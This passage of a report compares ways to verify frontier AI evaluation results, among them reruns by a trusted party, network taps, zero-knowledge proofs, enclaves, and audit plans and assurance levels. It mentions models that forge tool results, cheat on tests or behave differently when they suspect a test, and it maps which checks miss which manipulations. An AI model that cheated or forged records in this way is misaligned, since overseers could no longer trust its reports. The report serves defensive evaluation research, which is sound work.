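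The answers in the last column assume that the checker runs the right weights on the right input, and that the evaluator chose the seed. A developer that chooses its own seed could try many seeds and keep one that gives a convenient answer.

### Who can rerun a secret model

Whoever reruns a test needs the model's weights, but computing power is seldom a problem. At the prefill speeds implied by the FlashProve comparison, a machine with eight H100s could process a 10-million-token test of short questions with Maverick in under three minutes. Rerunning the whole test would take less computation than proving a small sample of it.

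The developer could rerun the model on a second set of machines, but then the evaluator would have to trust those machines instead. Rerunning still helps against a rogue employee who controls only one of the two systems, or a model that has taken over the test server, but not against the developer itself.

A government institute or another trusted body could hold a copy of the weights. This gives the evaluator an independent check but creates a second target for thieves. The copy could instead stay in a locked room at the developer's site, on machines that both sides have inspected and whose only outside connection is a narrow channel. They would need to return only a short result for each sampled answer, such as "match" or "no match", so the channel could be far too slow for anyone to steal the weights through it. Copying a terabyte of weights at one kilobyte a second would take more than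 30 years.

The weights could also sit in an enclave, though the evaluator would again be relying on a chip maker. Wherever the weights are, the checker has to hash them and compare the result with the developer's commitment. Otherwise the developer could put the same wrong checkpoint on both systems.

For the next few years, recomputation is probably more practical for long agent runs, because it is not limited to 1,024 tokens and works with ordinary floating-point models. Zero-knowledge proofs are better when a developer will not let anyone else hold the weights, or when thousands of customers want to check their own answers.

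### Network taps

A rerun can confirm only the records that somebody hands over, so it can't expose missing runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on verifying international agreements about AI, has proposed a design that uses network taps to address this. A network tap is a device attached to a cable that copies whatever passes along it. In an evaluation, it could work as follows:

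1. The evaluator and the developer inspect the servers and place a tap on every cable that connects them to the outside.
2. The tap records a hash of each message that enters or leaves, with the time.
3. After the test, the evaluator picks some periods at random.
4. The developer supplies the full messages for those periods, and the evaluator checks them against the hashes.
5. A trusted machine reruns the model on the inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

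The developer can't leave out an inconvenient run from a chosen period, because the tap would have recorded messages that the developer could not explain. It also can't invent a replacement, because the text has to match the hashes. Storage isn't much of an obstacle, since the full text of a 10-million-token test takes 40 MB at about four bytes per token.

The tap works only if data has no other way in or out, such as an unnoticed cable, a wireless device or a drive that someone carries out of the room. The rerun also requires decrypting any encrypted traffic, so the developer must keep the keys or place the tap where the messages are still readable.

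A server could also do work that never crosses the cable. If the harness and the model share a machine, a developer could run a test a hundred times inside it and send out only the best result. The evaluator can look for this by comparing the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If a server can produce 18 million tokens an hour and the tap accounts for 12 million, the other 6 million may be idle time or hidden runs. To find out which, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as the server's power consumption, or would have to keep the chips busy with work whose results can be checked.

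This is a lot of equipment for one evaluation. It makes more sense in a data centre that outsiders inspect continuously, perhaps under an international agreement. When evaluators test through the API, their harness already records every message it sends and receives, so a tap would mainly add evidence about the developer's other runs.

### Real calculations on false inputs

In the programming test, a valid proof or a matching rerun shows that the committed model produced the recorded text from the recorded input. This can expose an instruction that the developer deleted from the transcript, because the recorded input would no longer produce the recorded output. The evaluator has to see the whole input, including the system prompt. If the developer wants to keep the prompt secret, a proof could in principle refer to a commitment to the prompt, but the evaluator would then know only that the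 prompt was the same each time.

The input can still be false in other ways. Rerunning the model on the ExploitGym agents' false tool results would produce the same replies. To show that a tool result was real, somebody has to repeat the command in a fresh copy of the environment or compare the result with a record kept by another machine. Repeating the command works for a program that always gives the same output, but a web search may return something different an hour later.

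Proofs and reruns also help only partly with missing runs. If the evaluator assigns each run's task, system prompt and seed, and every tool gives the same results each time, a developer that starts ten copies of a run gets ten identical transcripts and can't pick a more favorable one. In real agent tests, however, commands take varying amounts of time and web pages change. Each difference can change what the model does next, so the developer could still keep the transcript it liked best.

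Anthropic suggests using proofs to document a failed search. According to 孙, a company could prove before releasing code that a given model had used at least 1 million tokens examining it without finding a vulnerability. The same approach could support a claim that a model had tried and failed to break into a test network. But proving how much text the model processed would not show that it searched well, because the developer could have used a weak prompt or a poor harness. The developer could also leave out an earlier attempt that succeeded.

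Even a complete set of proofs covers only what the model did with the test inputs. To learn how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test, the evaluator needs other inputs, preferably from ordinary use. FlashProve could help if the company attached proofs to its everyday answers, because customers and evaluators could then confirm that they were using the same weights. This check would not cover a different model that the company runs internally, because that model would have no customers to request proofs.

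## Costs and blind spots compared

A zero-knowledge proof can establish which model wrote an answer, but not whether the tool result it was answering was real. Every other check has gaps too, though often in different places. To compare them, suppose that one of six things has gone wrong in the programming test:

1. The developer's servers run a different model from the one the claim is about.
2. Somebody edits a transcript after the run.
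3. The developer leaves out runs in which the model cheated.
4. The developer invents whole transcripts.
5. The model forges a tool result during the run.
6. The records are genuine, but the model cheats only when it thinks nobody is testing it.

### What each method catches

An entry that begins with "If" means the method catches the manipulation only under that condition. The entries describe methods that the evaluator has set up properly, for example by having witnesses sign a log throughout the test.

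| Method | Wrong model | Later edits | Dropped runs | Invented transcripts | Forged tool results | Different behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and interviews | If staff know and say so | If staff know and say so | If staff know and say so | If staff know and say so | If staff know and say so | If staff know and say so |
| Embedded evaluators | If they can inspect the servers | If an earlier copy survives | If they can search all job records | If job records don't match | If the forgery left traces | If they can read records of ordinary use |
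| AI scanners | Missed | If the edit leaves a contradiction | Missed | Missed | If the forgery left traces | If the model writes that it suspects a test |
| Comparison with source records | If job records name the true checkpoint | If the source is unaltered | If an outsider counted the runs | If an outside log exists | If another machine logged the action | Missed |
| Statistical tests | If the evaluator has a trusted copy | If the edits are many or clumsy | If the evaluator can repeat the test | If the evaluator can repeat the test | Missed | Missed |
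| Commitments and witnessed logs | If someone later reruns the committed model | Caught | If no run takes place outside the log | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Remote attestation | If nobody has tampered with the hardware | If the enclave signs the transcript | If each run needs new input from the evaluator | If nobody has tampered with the hardware | Missed | Missed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Caught | If the edit affects the model's words | If the evaluator fixes every input | If the inputs are real | Missed | Missed |
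| Recomputation by a trusted party | Caught | If the edit affects the model's words | If the evaluator fixes every input | If the inputs are real | If someone also repeats the command | Missed |

Proofs and reruns do not catch every edit. If an employee deletes the line in which the model opened the answer file, the check fails because the shortened text no longer leads to the words recorded next. But if the employee changes only the last tool result, and the model wrote nothing after it, the check still passes.

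These entries also assume that somebody checks every token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a less demanding design, unconnected with Anthropic, that checks random samples of a model's ordinary floating-point calculations. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. That is acceptable for a customer, because the check would still catch a switch to a cheaper model, which would make nearly all of the calculation wrong, but an evaluator may care about a single altered command. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof, and a provider could still change one command in a long answer.

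A commitment alone doesn't catch a wrong model, because the server may have loaded a different file from the one the developer hashed.

None of the cryptographic methods catches a forged tool result, and Song lists the truth of tool outputs as something the design does not protect.

The last column has the fewest entries because filling it in requires the evaluator to see how the model behaves in ordinary use. If the developer uses the model only internally, the evaluator has to read the developer's own records.

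Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that all verification tools are imperfect and that governments will often need to combine tools so that one makes up for another's weakness. This works only if the tools fail for different reasons. If the developer has falsified the job records, for example, an embedded evaluator who reads them and a program that compares them with the transcripts will both be wrong.

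### What each method costs

The times in this table are rough estimates for one evaluation.

| Method | Computing | Staff time | Delay | Secrets exposed | Developer's cooperation | Ready for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and interviews | None | Days | Days to weeks | Some training methods | Written answers, access to staff | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Varies widely | Months | Weeks to months | Internal models and records | Access to offices, staff and systems | Yes, in pilots |
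| AI scanners | Grows with the length of transcripts | Days | Days | Transcripts | Supplying transcripts | Yes, with many errors |
| Comparison with source records | Little | Days | Days | Job records, raw output | Keeping and opening its records | Yes, where the records exist |
| Statistical tests | From under a dollar to the cost of a full test | Hours to days | Hours to days | Almost none | API access before release, none after | Yes |
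| Commitments and witnessed logs | Almost none | Days, mostly before the test | Almost none | Hashes only | Changes to its harness | The tools exist |
| Remote attestation | Small on suitable hardware | Weeks, to review the code | Weeks the first time | None, unless the enclave leaks | Running the test in an enclave | Only smaller models so far |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 70 to 95 times normal GPU time | Little after setup | Hours to days | None, if the proof hides the weights | Committing to weights and running the prover | Only for short texts |
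| Recomputation by a trusted party | About the cost of the original run, or less | Days | Hours to days after setup | Weights, to whoever reruns the model | Sharing or hosting a copy of the weights | Yes, if the developer agrees |

The time needed to compute a proof depends heavily on the system. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a leading prover that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. At that speed, a 10-million-token test would take 40 to 81 days, compared with one to three days for FlashProve.

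Some proof systems also leak information about the model's weights. *Sable* (2026) describes one and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. A single 10-million-token test could need more proofs than that. The leak is acceptable only if anyone can already download the model.

The developer's staff time is easy to overlook. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have nobody with both the experience and the time to set up safe access for evaluators, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. They also note that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Embedded evaluation takes the most labour. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will take 24 person-months, not counting the time of OpenAI's own staff.

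### Two weeks with a cooperative developer

Suppose a team of three evaluators has two working weeks, or about 240 hours in total. The developer has run the programming test 1,000 times on its own machines and reports that the model never cheated. The developer will share any records the team asks for. If the transcripts average 10,000 words, reading them all would take about 670 hours, so the team has to choose what to read.

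With a cooperative developer, the team should mainly worry about honest mistakes and about the model. It would be wasteful to spend the time on enclaves or proofs. A reasonable plan would be:

1. **Fix the records (15 hours).** The developer supplies a hash that covers every transcript and the full list of jobs. It also answers a short checklist about the checkpoint, the harness and any abandoned batches.
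2. **Match the records (40 hours).** Starting from the job list, software looks for each job's transcript and compares it with the token stream and the network records.
3. **Scan and read (90 hours).** An AI scanner searches all 1,000 transcripts for cheating. The team reads the 50 or so that it flags and another 50 at random.
4. **Repeat part of the test (35 hours).** The team runs the same tasks 300 times through the API in its own harness.
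5. **Look at ordinary use (40 hours).** The scanner searches records of the developer's own programmers using the model, and the team reads what it flags.

This leaves 20 hours for writing the report.

The hash prevents later disputes about which version of a file the team saw. Matching the records can reveal lost runs, a wrong checkpoint, or a command that reached the network but is missing from the transcript. The team's own 300 runs test whether the result depends on something in the developer's setup. If the model cheats in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will include cheating.

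The scan is useful only if the team knows how often the scanner misses cheating. If the team reads 50 unflagged transcripts and finds no cheating, the scanner could still have missed more than 50 cases. The team can learn more by mixing in 50 transcripts in which it told a model to cheat. If the scanner flags all 50, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of such cases, and the chance that it would miss both of two real cases is then below 1%. Real cheating may look different from the planted examples, so the team still reads some unflagged transcripts at random.

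If none of this turns up a problem, the team can report with 95% confidence that the checkpoint cheats in fewer than about 0.3% of runs under the tested conditions. The records of ordinary use support a weaker statement, because the programmers' tasks differ from those in the test and may offer fewer chances to cheat.

### Two weeks with a developer that may cheat

If the developer may be dishonest, its 1,000 transcripts lose most of their value. It could have run the real model with a hidden instruction not to cheat, and it also controls the job list, the token streams and the records of internal use. The team should spend most of its time producing new evidence:

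1. The team commits to a secret set of tasks. The developer then commits to a checkpoint, system prompt and safeguards.
2. The team runs 1,000 new tests through the API, keeps the tools on its own machines, and records network traffic on a separate one.
3. It scans and reads the new transcripts as before, and compares them with the developer's.
4. After the test, it picks 300 of the model's replies at random and asks a trusted body that holds the committed weights to rerun them.
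5. After release, it repeats some of the tasks through an ordinary customer account.

The second step deals with later edits, dropped runs and invented transcripts, because the team writes the records itself. It also puts the tool records where the model is less likely to reach them. Comparing the team's transcripts with the developer's may expose a hidden instruction in the developer's test, unless the developer has placed the same instruction behind the API.

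The rerun is the only step that can detect a wrong model before release. A sample of 300 replies should catch a developer that substituted one in 100. Few developers could arrange a rerun in two weeks unless a trusted body already held the weights. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal without good reason against the developer, as financial auditors do.

Without the rerun, the team can say only that whatever answered its requests rarely cheated. It also can't say much about behaviour outside tests, since the developer could choose which records of ordinary use to show or falsify them. The customer account helps with this only if the developer releases the model.

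### The four assurance levels

An evaluator who reports a result should also tell readers how much deception the checks could have caught. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The level describes how confident auditors can be in their conclusion, so a high-level audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

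| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and written statements from the company | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
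| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, and any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | New methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two-week plans would count as AAL-1 because they are short and cover one model, although they borrow some AAL-2 methods, such as repeating a sample of the developer's own tests. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but METR studied how fast AI was speeding up research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

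AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if a company with large resources takes every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the standard that countries need to verify an arms control treaty. It would require:

- tamper-evident logs across all the company's computers, built with open-source software whose security somebody has formally proved
- hardware attestation, and the dismantling of sample chips to look for tampering
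- several audit teams, chosen independently, that share no tools or suppliers
- inspections at short notice
- rewards for employees who reveal theft or hidden computing
- attempts by the auditors to defeat their own checks

No existing method or combination of methods meets this standard. Attestation comes closest to meeting AAL-4's hardware requirements, but someone with access to the machine may be able to defeat it cheaply. FlashProve doesn't depend on the hardware, but it handles only short texts. Logs don't show runs on unlogged computers, while AAL-4 auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden jobs. To do that, they would need to account for nearly all the company's computing power, which is still technically difficult.

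Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if major investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, given the current limits of attestation and proofs.

### Cryptography or people?

The main reason to fund cryptographic and hardware checks now is how long they take to build. Harack and colleagues judge that countries cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The countries would have to design and install special hardware, and build a data centre that all sides had inspected. Governments that wait to start this work until they want an agreement would have no way to check it. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

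FlashProve recently cut the time for proving a large model's answers from hours to seconds, though Anthropic still calls it "intermediate progress", as Constantin reports. Song, an independent researcher, ran early experiments cheaply on a consumer graphics card, but proving one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters still took 450 seconds on a larger card.

Proofs also avoid some of Gyges's objections to embedded evaluators, such as their social ties to the developer's staff. Every customer could notice if a developer stopped attaching proofs to its answers, but a developer can narrow an evaluator's access without the public learning of it, unless the evaluator has the right to say so.

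Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. A proof of a model's calculations would not have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff had decided to let the evaluation continue after a warning.

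At $3 an hour for an H100, the $400,000 in computing credits used in the Hugging Face investigation would pay for FlashProve to process about 53 billion tokens. Even if FlashProve could handle transcripts as long as those in the investigation, it would still have produced valid proofs for the ones in which the investigators found forged tool results.

People with access can still miss a lot. METR explains that OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information from the report. Apollo Research concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

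Which side is right depends mainly on what one expects to go wrong. The documented failures in frontier evaluations have mostly been mistakes, selective reporting and cheating by models, and people found them by asking questions, reading transcripts and comparing records. Nobody has caught a frontier developer forging transcripts, but this is weak evidence that none has, since few evaluators could have detected it. For evaluations in the next year or so, spending on people with deep access will probably expose more problems than spending on cryptographic proofs and secure hardware, especially if developers also adopt witnessed logs, which cost very little. Proofs and secure hardware become more important if governments come to rely on evidence from companies or countries they have reason to distrust.

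Funders can support more than one approach. Brundage and colleagues, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, call for both more auditors and research into the tools that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require. They estimate that even the top level would cost each company several million dollars a year. That is far less than the funding commitments METR alone has raised. Access is harder to get than money because only the developer can let evaluators rerun its model or inspect its data centres.
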